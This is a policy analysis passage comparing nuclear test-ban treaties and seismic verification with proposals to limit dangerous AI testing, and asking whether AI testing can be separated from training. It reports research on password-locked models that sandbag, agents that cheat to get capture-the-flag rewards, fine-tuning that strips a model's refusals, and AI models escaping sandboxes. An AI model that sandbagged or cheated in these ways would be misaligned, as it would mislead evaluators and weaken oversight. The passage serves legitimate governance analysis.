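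Better laboratories may also make states willing to trust a wider range of designs. *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reposted by nuclear-news, describes a fusion plant under construction in New Mexico that will expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast. Such tests help show whether old weapons still work and whether new designs will work as intended. The Trump administration has reversed an Obama-era policy against new warheads. If the United States now deploys a substantially new warhead without a test explosion, the test ban will have restrained weapons less than the National Research Council believed.

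### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a closer precedent for AI in one respect, because it restricted the testing of systems that did not yet exist. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their defences against long-range missiles so small that neither could expect to survive the other's retaliation. The treaty allowed each side two sites, each with up to 100 interceptors, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Article V also barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying any missile defence system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

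Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on developing such systems began with field testing of a prototype or a "breadboard model", a rough working assembly of the parts. Research and testing inside a laboratory remained legal. Smith said verification was an important reason for this choice. Each government could observe the other's field tests using satellites and other intelligence, but could not see what went on in its laboratories.

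This understanding lasted until the Strategic Defense Initiative gave the United States a reason to want a different one. President Reagan announced the initiative in 1983 as a large research programme on missile defence that included lasers and other weapons in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the testing of defences based on new physical principles.

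Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had worked out the argument. The treaty described a missile defence as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. On Sofaer's broad reading, the bans in Article V covered only those 1972 technologies. He thought lasers came under a separate agreed statement that restricted only their deployment. That statement called for discussions if either side created defences based on other physical principles. Supporters of the traditional reading replied that the word "currently" made the list illustrative, so Article V covered every technology. In their view, the agreed statement concerned only fixed land-based defences, the one category that Article V left open.

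Smith and most of the other American negotiators rejected the new reading, as did the Soviet government. Within days the secretary of state, George Shultz, said that the broad reading was justified but that the programme would keep to the narrow one. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, studied the records and argued in 1987 that the Senate had approved the treaty on the narrow reading. Congress then refused to fund tests that went beyond it. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

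The clearest evidence that the treaty held back testing comes from its last months. In October 2001 the Pentagon said it had postponed plans to track missiles with a ship's radar during tests because this might have broken the treaty. President Bush announced in December that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended six months later. The evidence is much weaker for the lasers of the 1980s. A panel of the American Physical Society concluded in 1987 that scientists would need at least another decade of research to learn whether such weapons could work, so the treaty was probably not the main obstacle.

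For AI, the equivalent of field testing would be a trial against live systems on the internet, while a trial in a sandbox would count as laboratory work. The owners of the live systems might notice a field trial but not a sandbox one. But allowing only laboratory work would restrict AI development less than it did missile defence. Engineers could not find out in a laboratory whether a laser would destroy a missile in flight, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed only a browser's source code and some computing time to produce a working attack on the browser. The dispute of 1985 also suggests that it is risky to tie definitions to one generation of technology. If a law defined dangerous tests by today's benchmarks or model designs, a developer with a new kind of system could argue that the law did not apply.

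### Other explanations for restraint

The need to test was never the only obstacle to nuclear weapons, and most states without the weapons could have overcome it. Carl Robichaud argues in Asterisk that only nine countries have the bomb mainly because most others decided that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. American and Soviet security guarantees reduced the need for a bomb. Export controls, sanctions and the threat of attack made pursuing one harder and riskier, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped make it normal to go without. Robichaud identifies enriched uranium and plutonium as the choke point. These factors could have limited the number of nuclear states without any test ban.

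The early test limits also did little to slow the growth of the superpowers' arsenals. According to Robichaud, the two states had a combined 57,000 weapons at the end of the Cold War, when the 1963 treaty had been in place for more than 25 years and the 150-kiloton limit for about 15. The treaties limited certain experiments but not how many copies of a tested warhead either state could build.

The evidence that test limits had a real effect is strongest for new two-stage warhead designs since the 1990s, because the physics explains why a state would need to test them and the historical record is consistent with that. But only India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which had signed the CTBT, have wanted a new warhead enough to break the moratorium since then. The other nuclear powers may have refrained because the norm against testing is strong, or because they were content with the weapons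 they had.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

Test limits worked best when a state could not trust a weapon without a full test. AI meets this condition only in part. The abilities of an untested model are uncertain, much as the performance of an untested thermonuclear warhead is, but hackers can tolerate failed attempts, and ordinary use reveals many of a model's skills. For those skills, a model is more like the gun-type bomb, which its designers trusted without a full test.

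Test results also stay useful much longer for warheads than for AI models. Data from a 1985 American explosion can still help scientists judge a weapon of the same design. A new AI model can go out of date in months, and its abilities can change from one checkpoint to the next. A ban on AI tests might therefore restrict experienced developers more than the CTBT restricts experienced nuclear powers. These developers would keep some advantages, such as skilled staff and knowledge of how to elicit a model's abilities, but they would lose the warnings that tests provide. That loss has no close parallel in the nuclear case, because an untested warhead does not acquire abilities its designers never intended.

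Live tests are easier to replace in AI than in nuclear weapons development. Nuclear laboratories needed decades of real explosions to check their computer models. A practice network is made of the same software as a real one, so a developer could immediately replace most live trials of a hacking model with simulated ones. The AI Security Institute's practice networks still differ from real ones because they have no active defenders, but a ban on live tests alone would leave developers with most of what they need to improve a hacking model.

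Nuclear test bans also worked partly because weapons developers had to test repeatedly. A cheat with a 90% chance of hiding each explosion has only a 35% chance of hiding ten. AI evaluators run hacking tests thousands of times, but in data centres full of other work, where one more run adds little to the chance of discovery. Rules on activity that outsiders cannot see have a poor record. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how it failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme that defectors eventually exposed. Some AI developers also run tests during training, which would make a separate limit on testing harder to define.

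Nuclear negotiators could ignore a tester's purpose because hardly anyone needed peaceful explosions. Timerbaev writes that the Americans lost interest in them fairly quickly, since the economic returns were small. Banning hacking tests regardless of purpose would do far more harm, because companies and governments use the same tests to find and fix flaws. Exempting defensive tests would recreate the problem that the 1976 treaty was meant to solve, since an attacker could describe its tests as defensive.

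Governments also accepted most of these limits when they had little left to gain from the tests. The leading AI developers are nowhere near that point, so a rule that they would all accept today would probably restrict them little. Such a rule could still be worth having. Baker (2023) observes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that all the strongest systems for checking nuclear agreements grew out of weaker ones. The nearest equivalent to the 1963 treaty would be a rule that keeps dangerous tests inside sandboxes. AI models have already escaped from sandboxes, and underground explosions leaked radioactive material across borders several times, but the 1963 treaty still greatly reduced the harm to outsiders. Developers could keep improving their models under such a rule, as the nuclear powers kept improving their warheads through underground tests.

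## How nuclear tests are detected

A test ban restrains a government only if it expects others to notice when it cheats. Explosions in the atmosphere are fairly easy to detect because fallout drifts across borders. When a test is underground, the rock hides the flash and traps most of the radioactive material, so other countries have to rely mainly on ground shaking. When scientists first met to discuss monitoring a complete ban, in 1958, they had records from only one underground test. Seismologists needed decades of research, and some cooperation between governments that deeply distrusted each other, to learn to read such records reliably.

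### From the explosion to the evidence

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction. This produces strong P-waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the direction of travel, as air does in a sound wave. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which mostly produces S-waves and waves that run along the Earth's surface. S-waves move the ground sideways and travel at about 60% of the speed of P-waves.

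At long range, analysts distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing P-waves with surface waves. A shallow earthquake makes much larger surface waves than an explosion with P-waves of the same size. The surface waves from a small explosion disappear in background noise, so analysts compare its high-frequency P-waves and S-waves instead, which requires stations within about 1,600 kilometres. The National Research Council reported in 2012 that this method could identify explosions as small as a few tons in many parts of the world.

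To locate an event, analysts guess its position, depth and time, calculate when the waves should have reached each station, and adjust the guess until the calculated times match the recorded ones. Waves travel at different speeds through different rocks, so analysts also correct these calculations using past events whose locations they know. An event more than ten kilometres down is almost certainly not an explosion, because it is hard to place a bomb that deep.

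Analysts also have to sort through many other seismic events. About 21 a day exceed magnitude 4, and the number rises roughly tenfold for each unit below that. Mines add explosions, some larger than a kiloton. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, found about a hundred times fewer detectable mine blasts than the amount of explosive would suggest, although some experts had feared in the early 1990s that these blasts would swamp any monitoring system. Miners set off many small charges in sequence to break up the rock, which typically makes the signal 30 to 100 times weaker than that of a single explosion of the same total size.

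Seismic waves can show that an explosion took place but not that it was nuclear, since a large enough chemical charge would produce much the same record. The best proof is radioactive xenon, a gas that a nuclear explosion creates in several forms. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can escape through cracks in the rock, either immediately or over weeks. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release these forms of xenon, but in different proportions. Analysts combine the measurements with weather records to work out where the gas came from.

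Underground nuclear tests often leave no detectable radioactive xenon. After North Korea's first test, in October 2006, a station in northern Canada detected xenon about two weeks later. Nobody reported any after the second test, in 2009, although that explosion was larger. The National Research Council estimated that xenon might be detectable off-site after at least half of all underground tests of around a kiloton or more, so a lack of xenon is only weak evidence that no test took place.

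Under the CTBT, inspectors could then search up to 1,000 square kilometres on the ground for disturbed soil, drill holes, aftershocks and radioactive gas, and could ask for permission to drill. The inspected state could close off up to 50 square kilometres in small patches, though this might show inspectors where to look. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would first have to approve any inspection, and some experts doubt they would. The National Research Council expected an unhindered inspection to have a good chance of finding evidence of a test above about 0.1 kilotons, if monitors had located the test precisely enough.

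No such inspection can take place until the treaty is in force. So far the monitoring organisation has only been able to hold exercises, including one at a former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan in 2008. It chose Namibia to host a full-scale exercise in 2026, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*.

### The International Monitoring System

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) already runs the treaty's sensor network on a provisional basis. The planned total is 337 facilities in 89 countries, according to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*.

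| Type of facility | Planned number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | Record ground motion and send the data continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | Record ground motion and send the data on request |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Detect sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Detect very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Collect radioactive particles; 40 also measure xenon |
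| Laboratories | 16 | Analyse radioactive samples |

By February 2026 the CTBTO had certified 307 of these, or 91% (CTBTO 2026). The network was much smaller when the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and even in October 2000 only three stations were certified.

Coverage is best in the environments where the 1963 treaty already banned tests. The National Research Council put the detection limit for underwater explosions at ten tons or less everywhere, and below one ton in most of the open ocean. It expected the full network to have about a 97% chance of detecting radioactive particles from a one-kiloton atmospheric explosion within two weeks.

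The CTBTO collects and processes the data, but the treaty leaves it to member states to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The United States' own sensors, including satellites and air-sampling aircraft, are better, but it keeps much of that information secret, which makes it hard to use in a public accusation. But every member can examine the CTBTO's data, and countries can also use records from thousands of earthquake stations unconnected to the treaty.

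### How large was the explosion?

Seismologists estimate yield from magnitude, a logarithmic measure on which each whole unit means waves ten times larger. For explosions in hard rock under old, stable parts of the Earth's crust, the National Research Council gives this formula:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log<sub>10</sub>(yield in kilotons)

Khalturin and colleagues estimate a test's seismic magnitude as 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y), where Y is the yield in kilotons. They trace this formula to a 1992 analysis of tests at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. It gives a magnitude of 4.45 for one kiloton and about 6.1 for 150 kilotons, the limit in the 1974 treaty. The formula fits tests above about a kiloton, which testers buried deeper as the yield increased. For events below magnitude 4, the National Research Council replaces 0.75 with 1, because testers are unlikely to bury a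 tiny explosion as deep as the usual formula implies.

A cheat could try to weaken the signal by decoupling, or setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. A bomb normally melts and crushes the rock around it, but in a big enough cavity, most of the energy heats and compresses the air, and the walls spring back without breaking. The United States tried this in 1966 with a 0.38-kiloton explosion, Sterling, in a cavity that an earlier test had left in Mississippi salt. The seismic waves were about 70 times smaller than they would have been without the cavity.

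Dividing the size of the waves by 70 lowers the magnitude by log<sub>10</sub>(70), or about 1.85. A fully decoupled one-kiloton test would therefore register about 2.6 instead of 4.45. (Dividing the yield by 70 in the formula above gives 3.1, but that yield is well below the range where the formula applies.) For salt at Azgir, a Soviet site where the cavity was unusually deep, the National Research Council calculates 2.4.

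The table compares these results with two North Korean tests and with the network's published detection limits. Each limit is the magnitude at which at least three primary stations, enough to locate an event, have a 90% chance of recording it. The limits are for late 2007, when 38 of the 50 primary stations were sending data.

| Event or limit | Magnitude |
|---|---|
| 150 kilotons in hard rock | 6.1 |
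| North Korean test, September 2017 | about 6.1 |
| 1 kiloton in hard rock | 4.45 |
| North Korean test, October 2006 | 4.1 |
| 90% detection limit, whole world | 3.8 |
| 90% detection limit, Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America | 3.4 |
| 1 kiloton, fully decoupled | 2.6 |

The 2006 explosion was weak, probably because the bomb partly failed, yet 22 of the network's stations recorded it. The formula gives a yield of about a third of a kiloton, which agrees with the American government's statement that it was below one kiloton. For the 2017 test, the formula gives roughly 160 kilotons. Published estimates vary widely because the result also depends on the depth of the explosion and the local rock, but no one could have mistaken an event of that size for a routine tremor. Baker found no known major failure of the test-ban monitoring network, though a test that everyone missed would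 not be among the known failures.

### Why decoupling is difficult

An event below the 90% detection limit may still have a 50% or 20% chance of detection, so the last line of the table does not show that a careful cheat could hide a one-kiloton test. A summary of the 2012 assessment by the National Academies, the research council's parent body, considers a cheat who will accept no more than a 10% risk of detection. Across Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America, this cheat would have to stay below one kiloton even with perfect decoupling.

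Decoupling also works less well at high frequencies. According to the National Research Council, it reduces the signal from a one-kiloton explosion by a factor of about 70 at low frequencies, about 30 at 15 cycles per second, and about 10 at 25 cycles per second. Nearby stations can often record waves of up to 20 cycles per second where the rock carries them well, as it does in most of Russia and all of North Korea.

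Large explosions are harder to muffle. In 1976 the Soviet Union set off 8 to 10 kilotons at Azgir, in a cavity 74 metres across that a 64-kiloton explosion had made five years earlier. The bomb was too powerful for the cavity to muffle fully, and the seismic waves were reduced by a factor of only 12 to 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the test. Computer models that matched the Sterling result had predicted a reduction by a factor of 50 to 65 for this explosion, so a government planning to cheat could not safely rely on such models.

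The cavity is also hard to build in secret. Muffling a one-kiloton explosion takes a spherical hole about 25 metres in radius and roughly a kilometre down, so the builders would have to remove some 65,000 cubic metres of material without being noticed. Water can dissolve such a hole in salt, but the builders would then have to dispose of about eight times its volume in brine. North Korea has no known salt deposits, and the Russian, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani test sites lack thick enough ones. Hard rock is more expensive to dig and full of cracks through which xenon can leak. The National Research Council advises monitors to assume that a cavity in hard rock reduces the seismic signal by a factor of at most 40, and thinks a cautious cheat would count on a factor of only 10 to 20 and stay below half a kiloton.

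A government could instead hide a test among the blasts at a mine, but the mine would need to produce unusually strong signals, and such mines are rare enough for monitors to give them special attention. Monitors can't rule out either method for very low yields. Both become much riskier at the several kilotons a newcomer would need to test a two-stage warhead, and riskier still if it has to repeat the test.

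### The quarrel over inspections

In July 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how little data the scientists had. The only underground test had been Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion in Nevada the year before. The US Atomic Energy Commission had announced that nobody detected it more than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away, but had to raise the figure to 3,700 kilometres after scientists protested.

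The experts agreed quite easily on how to detect tests in the air and the sea. One method they recommended was sampling radioactive debris. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart would detect fallout from a one-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere 5 to 20 days later, but would locate the explosion only roughly.

The experts at the conference had only one accepted way to recognise an underground explosion. Its first P-wave should push the ground upwards at every distant station, whereas an earthquake's should pull it downwards at some of them. The direction is hard to see when the signal is weak, and the Western experts pointed out that a host country could reverse the recorded direction by swapping a few wires. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts, while two American physicists calculated that reliable identification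 down to one kiloton would take about 650. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which was supposed to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more.

The agreement soon fell apart. In January 1959 the United States presented data from new Nevada tests and said the same network would work reliably only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes there were and underestimated both how well a network could detect them and how strong a signal an explosion produces.

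That year the physicist Albert Latter also introduced the theory of decoupling and calculated that decoupling could make signals 300 times weaker. The Soviet delegates were outraged that the Americans were inventing ways to break a treaty they were supposed to be negotiating. They could not fault the theory but said nobody had shown it would work in practice.

If instruments could not identify every event, inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious ones. The Western powers wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically, while the Soviet Union feared espionage and wanted a veto. In 1961 the United States asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. After the Cuban Missile Crisis the American demand fell to between eight and ten, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three. The Americans also wanted seven unmanned seismic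 stations on Soviet soil, and the Soviets would allow three.

In July 1963 the two sides gave up and left underground tests out of the treaty. Doubts about seismology were an important reason, but Richards and Zavales think that Kennedy probably lacked the Senate votes for a complete ban even if he and Khrushchev had agreed on a number. They also argue that the experts were answering a partly political question. Seismologists can estimate how many small tests a network would miss, but how many missed tests a country should tolerate is a political decision.

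Methods improved quickly after that. The United States raised its spending on basic seismology from about $0.7 million a year before 1960 to around $18 million a year, as an official panel had recommended. Part of the money paid for a worldwide network of standard seismographs, which had 120 stations at its peak, according to *Seismograph diplomacy* (2020). The Eastern Bloc, China and France did not take part. More than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades supplied the data that the Geneva experts had lacked. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. The network proposed at Geneva, which was never built, would have done about ten times better than that standard.

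### The dispute over Soviet yields

Early negotiators assumed that a given yield would produce about the same magnitude anywhere, though there were signs that this was wrong. In 1960 the Soviet Union set off 660 tons of TNT in Kyrgyzstan and reported signals as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Latter refused to believe the report without more details, but modern formulas suggest that it was accurate.

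In December 1961, the United States set off a three-kiloton explosion in salt in New Mexico and recorded stronger waves than a five-kiloton test had produced in Nevada. Richards and Zavales write that seismologists placed the New Mexico explosion about 130 kilometres underground, when it was actually at a depth of around 350 metres. The rules then under discussion would have classified it as an earthquake.

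An explosion of a given yield registers a lower magnitude in Nevada than in Kazakhstan because the hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while the older, cooler rock beneath Kazakhstan lets more of it through. Khalturin and colleagues give a separate formula for Nevada, 3.92 + 0.81 × log<sub>10</sub>(yield), which produces magnitudes about half a unit lower. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would register 6.1, and an analyst who applied the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons.

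This became a serious dispute after 1976, when both governments began to observe the 150-kiloton limit. American officials corrected for geology but disagreed about how much, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty. Many seismologists thought the correction was too small and that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit, but they could not prove it because they had no independent measurement of a Soviet test's yield.

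American and Soviet scientists began cooperating in September 1987, when they set off three chemical explosions of 9 to 20 tons in Kazakhstan and recorded the seismic waves. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each government let the other's specialists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. Soviet scientists went to Nevada in August, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk in September. The visitors lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up as it spread through the rock, and they calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened.

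Both sides could then compare this measurement with the seismic record. A later seismic estimate for the Semipalatinsk explosion was about 112 kilotons, well under the limit. Better theory had narrowed the dispute, but settling it required access to the test sites. The experiment also helped the governments agree on new verification rules, including measurements at each other's sites, and the 1974 treaty came into force in 1990.

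### Very small explosions and zero yield

The smallest tests are the hardest to verify. All the signatories understand the CTBT to ban nuclear explosions of any yield, according to a group of senior advisers quoted by the CTBTO (2019). Subcritical experiments, which stop short of a chain reaction, are legal. A test that goes slightly further and releases as much nuclear energy as a few kilograms of TNT is illegal, but distant seismometers cannot distinguish it from a subcritical experiment.

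Tests this small are of limited use, and the National Research Council thought Russia and China were best able to learn from yields up to about a ton. The greater danger may be political, since one side can suspect the other of cheating and neither can prove its case.

In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. According to NDTV, he said that China had used decoupling to hide it. China denied the accusation and said that the United States wanted a pretext to resume its own tests. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, later said that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres away, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, according to The Annapurna Express' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, which draws on a Reuters story. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that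 the event was anything other than an explosion.

The monitoring organisation, the CTBTO, was much more cautious. On 6 February it said that its network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day in question, and that closer analysis had not changed this view (CTBTO, 2026). Eleven days later it added that the network had picked up two very small events in the area, 12 seconds apart. The coordinates it gave are about 60 kilometres apart, though locations for such weak events can be far off. Both events were well below the limit of about 500 tonnes at which the CTBTO says it can identify an event as consistent with a nuclear test, and the data alone could not show what had caused them. That limit is higher than some of the figures from 2012, perhaps because one number has to cover regions where waves travel poorly. For such regions, the National Research Council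 gave a worldwide limit of 560 tons.

A magnitude of 2.75 could come from explosions of very different sizes or from a small earthquake. The magnitude formula, adjusted for small events, gives a yield of about 20 tons for an explosion in solid rock. If a cavity had weakened the waves by a factor of 10 to 20, about what a cautious violator could expect at Lop Nor, the yield would have been 200 to 400 tons. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) re-examined the data by searching for matches with the waveforms of known events. He gives three possibilities: the test was too small for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or there was no test.

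The public evidence neither establishes nor rules out that China conducted a nuclear test, though the American government may have secret intelligence that strengthens its case. An inspection soon after the event might have found xenon or a fresh cavity, but nobody could order an inspection because the treaty is not in force. In the meantime, the Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites. The National Research Council estimated that instruments at a site could lower the detection limit to about five tons. In one American trial, seismometers about a kilometre away easily detected an experiment that used a few kilograms of explosive.

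## Whether AI testing can be separated from training

Governments could ban nuclear tests without regulating the rest of weapons work because an explosion is a distinct event. But much of AI training consists of giving a model tasks and scoring the results, which is also how developers test it. Legislators who want to restrict dangerous tests must therefore define which scored tasks count as tests. This is fairly easy for some kinds of testing and nearly impossible for others.

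### One loop for both

In reinforcement learning, a program selects a task and the model attempts it, usually several times. A grader, often another program, scores each attempt, for example with 1 for capturing a flag and 0 for failing. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, and the cycle starts again. An evaluation follows the same steps but leaves the weights unchanged.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, split their chips into two groups. Generators run the model to produce attempts, which is ordinary inference, and trainers calculate the model's new weights. If someone switched off the trainers, the generators would be running an evaluation.

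Training and testing also concern the same quantity, the model's expected score. In simplified notation, the definition in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) is:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a task from some collection, y for the model's attempt at it, and R for the grader's score, between 0 and 1. E means the average over all the tasks and attempts that could come up. Nobody can calculate that average exactly, so a tester runs N attempts and takes the mean of their scores:

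J(θ) ≈ (R<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub> + … + R<sub>N</sub>) / N

If a model captures the flag in 50 of 1,000 attempts, the estimate is 0.05, and the true value probably lies between about 0.036 and 0.064. Training uses the same scores to push J upwards:

new θ = θ + step size × estimated slope of J

The slope is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise J fastest. To estimate it, Khatri and colleagues have the model attempt each task 16 times and compare each score with the average of the 16. If one attempt succeeds and 15 fail, the average is about 0.06, so the success gets +0.94 and each failure gets −0.06. The software then makes the successful attempt more likely and the others slightly less likely. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the weights don't change. A model with a 5% success rate on every task would fail all 16 attempts on about 44% of tasks.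 A tester can still learn from those failures. Apart from that difference, testing and training can use the same tasks, grader and attempts.

### How tests end up in training

Developers usually measure J repeatedly while raising it. For example, Anthropic scores snapshots of its models throughout training. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 mathematics problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 updates to the weights. Their longest run lasted 7,400 updates, which implies 74 rounds of testing and more than a million attempts.

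They did not train the model on those problems, but the scores guided their decisions. They fitted this curve to them:

score = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

C is the computation used so far, R<sub>0</sub> the starting score, A the score's ceiling, C<sub>mid</sub> the computation at which the model has made half its gain, and B the steepness of the rise. A curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours closely predicted the second half. The researchers could therefore compare training methods on short runs and drop the poor ones. They found, for example, that more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer that could not score hacking tasks would be unable to compare methods for improving hacking in this way, even if it never trained on a test.

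A benchmark with an automatic grader can also be used for training. *TRACE* (2026) defines a training environment as a set of tasks, rules for how the environment responds to the model, a reward, and a label for success or failure. A capture-the-flag test fits this definition unchanged. In *RLVE* (2025), researchers built 400 automatically graded environments and kept 50 for testing, which were tests only because the researchers left them out of training.

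Commercial tools make it easy to turn a test into training. Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public library of environments, describes training environments and tests of AI agents as "basically the same thing". Its library includes both well-known benchmarks and training tasks, according to Hugging Face's *Exploring Environments Hub*. A recipe in Thinking Machines' *RL Training with Tinker + Environments Hub (Verifiers)* lets customers use any text-based environment in the library for reinforcement learning. AutomationBench, a benchmark built with Prime Intellect's tools, tests models on office workflows, and Anthropic reports its newest model's results on it. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* advertises that a customer can go from the benchmark to a training run with "1 command". It also reports that about 11 hours of training on 2,500 tasks built with Nvidia raised a model's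 score on a public version of the benchmark from 34.0% to 57.7%.

OpenAI has done the same with dangerous skills. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, the company trained one of them to be as good as possible at biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The biology training data included several public test sets, one of which measures knowledge useful for weapons. For hacking, the company trained the model on high-school and university-level capture-the-flag puzzles, used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop, and saved the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

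Developers keep some tests out of training so that the scores stay informative. But this excludes only the specific test questions, and the training questions can be of almost the same kind.

Transcripts of successful attempts are also useful for training. If a model attempts hacking tasks 1,000 times and succeeds 5% of the time, the test produces about 50 examples of successful attacks. A developer can then train the model to imitate only those successes. If that raised the success rate to 10%, another 1,000 attempts would produce about 100 examples.

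Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, used this method on a larger scale. They built 658 capture-the-flag challenges and had two existing models attempt them repeatedly, sometimes with hints from published solutions. The models produced 1,006 successful transcripts covering 274 challenges. The researchers kept at most two per challenge and dropped the very long ones, which left 486. Training other models on these raised their scores on three separate hacking benchmarks by up to 9.9 percentage points. Transcripts from testing one model can therefore be used to improve another's hacking skills.

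The method can also train models to cheat. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that these pipelines check only whether the model obtained the flag, not how, before using the transcript for training. If the model found the flag by cheating, its successor would be trained on that example.

Elicitation can require training as well. Wallace and colleagues studied what an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars could do with gpt-oss. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero, and then trained it on biology or hacking tasks. The resulting biology model did worse than o3, an existing OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. This helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss.

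Training may also be the best way to find abilities that a model hides. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, two of which would deliberately perform below their ability unless they received a secret password. A second team, working mainly with prompts and transcripts, did badly at identifying them and declared that one of them was "the only model that should be deployed". The second team then trained this model on a single correct example. Its scores rose sharply across many tasks, and the team's confidence that it was hiding something went from 25% to 96%.

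However, the same treatment raised some honest models' scores, including one model's score on difficult science questions. When a score rises after training, testers cannot always tell whether they have revealed a skill or taught it.

### Tests that stand apart

Some other tests are separate events with their own people, sites and contracts. In one exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates worked alongside specialists in language models. They had 16 hours to devise a way of making crops resistant to an engineered pathogen, and independent experts graded their plans. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task said it would have been impossible without the model. A developer could hardly repeat this after every 100 training updates, because each score takes hours of experts' time. Anthropic says it may omit human uplift trials for models that do not advance the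 frontier, which suggests it does not need them to build a model. Laboratory work is at least as easy to distinguish from training, because it needs benches, materials and biosafety procedures.

Outside red-teamers work under contract, and a developer can let them use a finished model without letting them change its weights. But the developer can still receive their transcripts. Anthropic says it pays workers to help improve its models through tasks that include adversarial testing. A rule meant to keep red-teaming separate from training would therefore have to cover what developers do with the results.

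Tests against live systems need a connection to an outside network, which the operator can refuse to provide. This resembles the ABM Treaty's distinction between field and laboratory tests. But models can also reach live systems during training, so regulating the connection would be safer than relying on the developer to call the activity a test.

| Test | How separable from training | Main reason |
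|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | Very | Needs its own site, staff and materials |
| Trials with human volunteers | Very | People are too slow and expensive to include in a training loop |
| Tests against live systems | Largely | Need an outside connection, though training runs can have one too |
| Outside red-teaming of a finished model | Largely | Testers cannot change the weights, but the developer may reuse transcripts |
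| Automated benchmark run on a finished model | Slightly | The same tasks and grader can serve for training |
| Scoring of saved versions during training | Hardly | The scores guide the training run |
| Elicitation by further training | Not at all | The test changes the weights |

A law limited to the tests in the upper half of the table would be workable. It could protect outsiders from live hacking trials and prevent risky experiments with pathogens. But it would do little to slow the growth of dangerous skills, because developers get most of their guidance, and much of their training material, from the automated tests in the lower half.

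### Drawing the line at a change in the weights

The most obvious legal definition of a test is an activity that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The European Commission (2025) uses a version of this definition in its guidelines on the AI Act to decide which computation counts towards a model's training total. Models whose total exceeds certain thresholds face extra duties. Developers must count all computation that directly contributes to changing the weights, but may leave out "purely diagnostic processes" that do not improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming.

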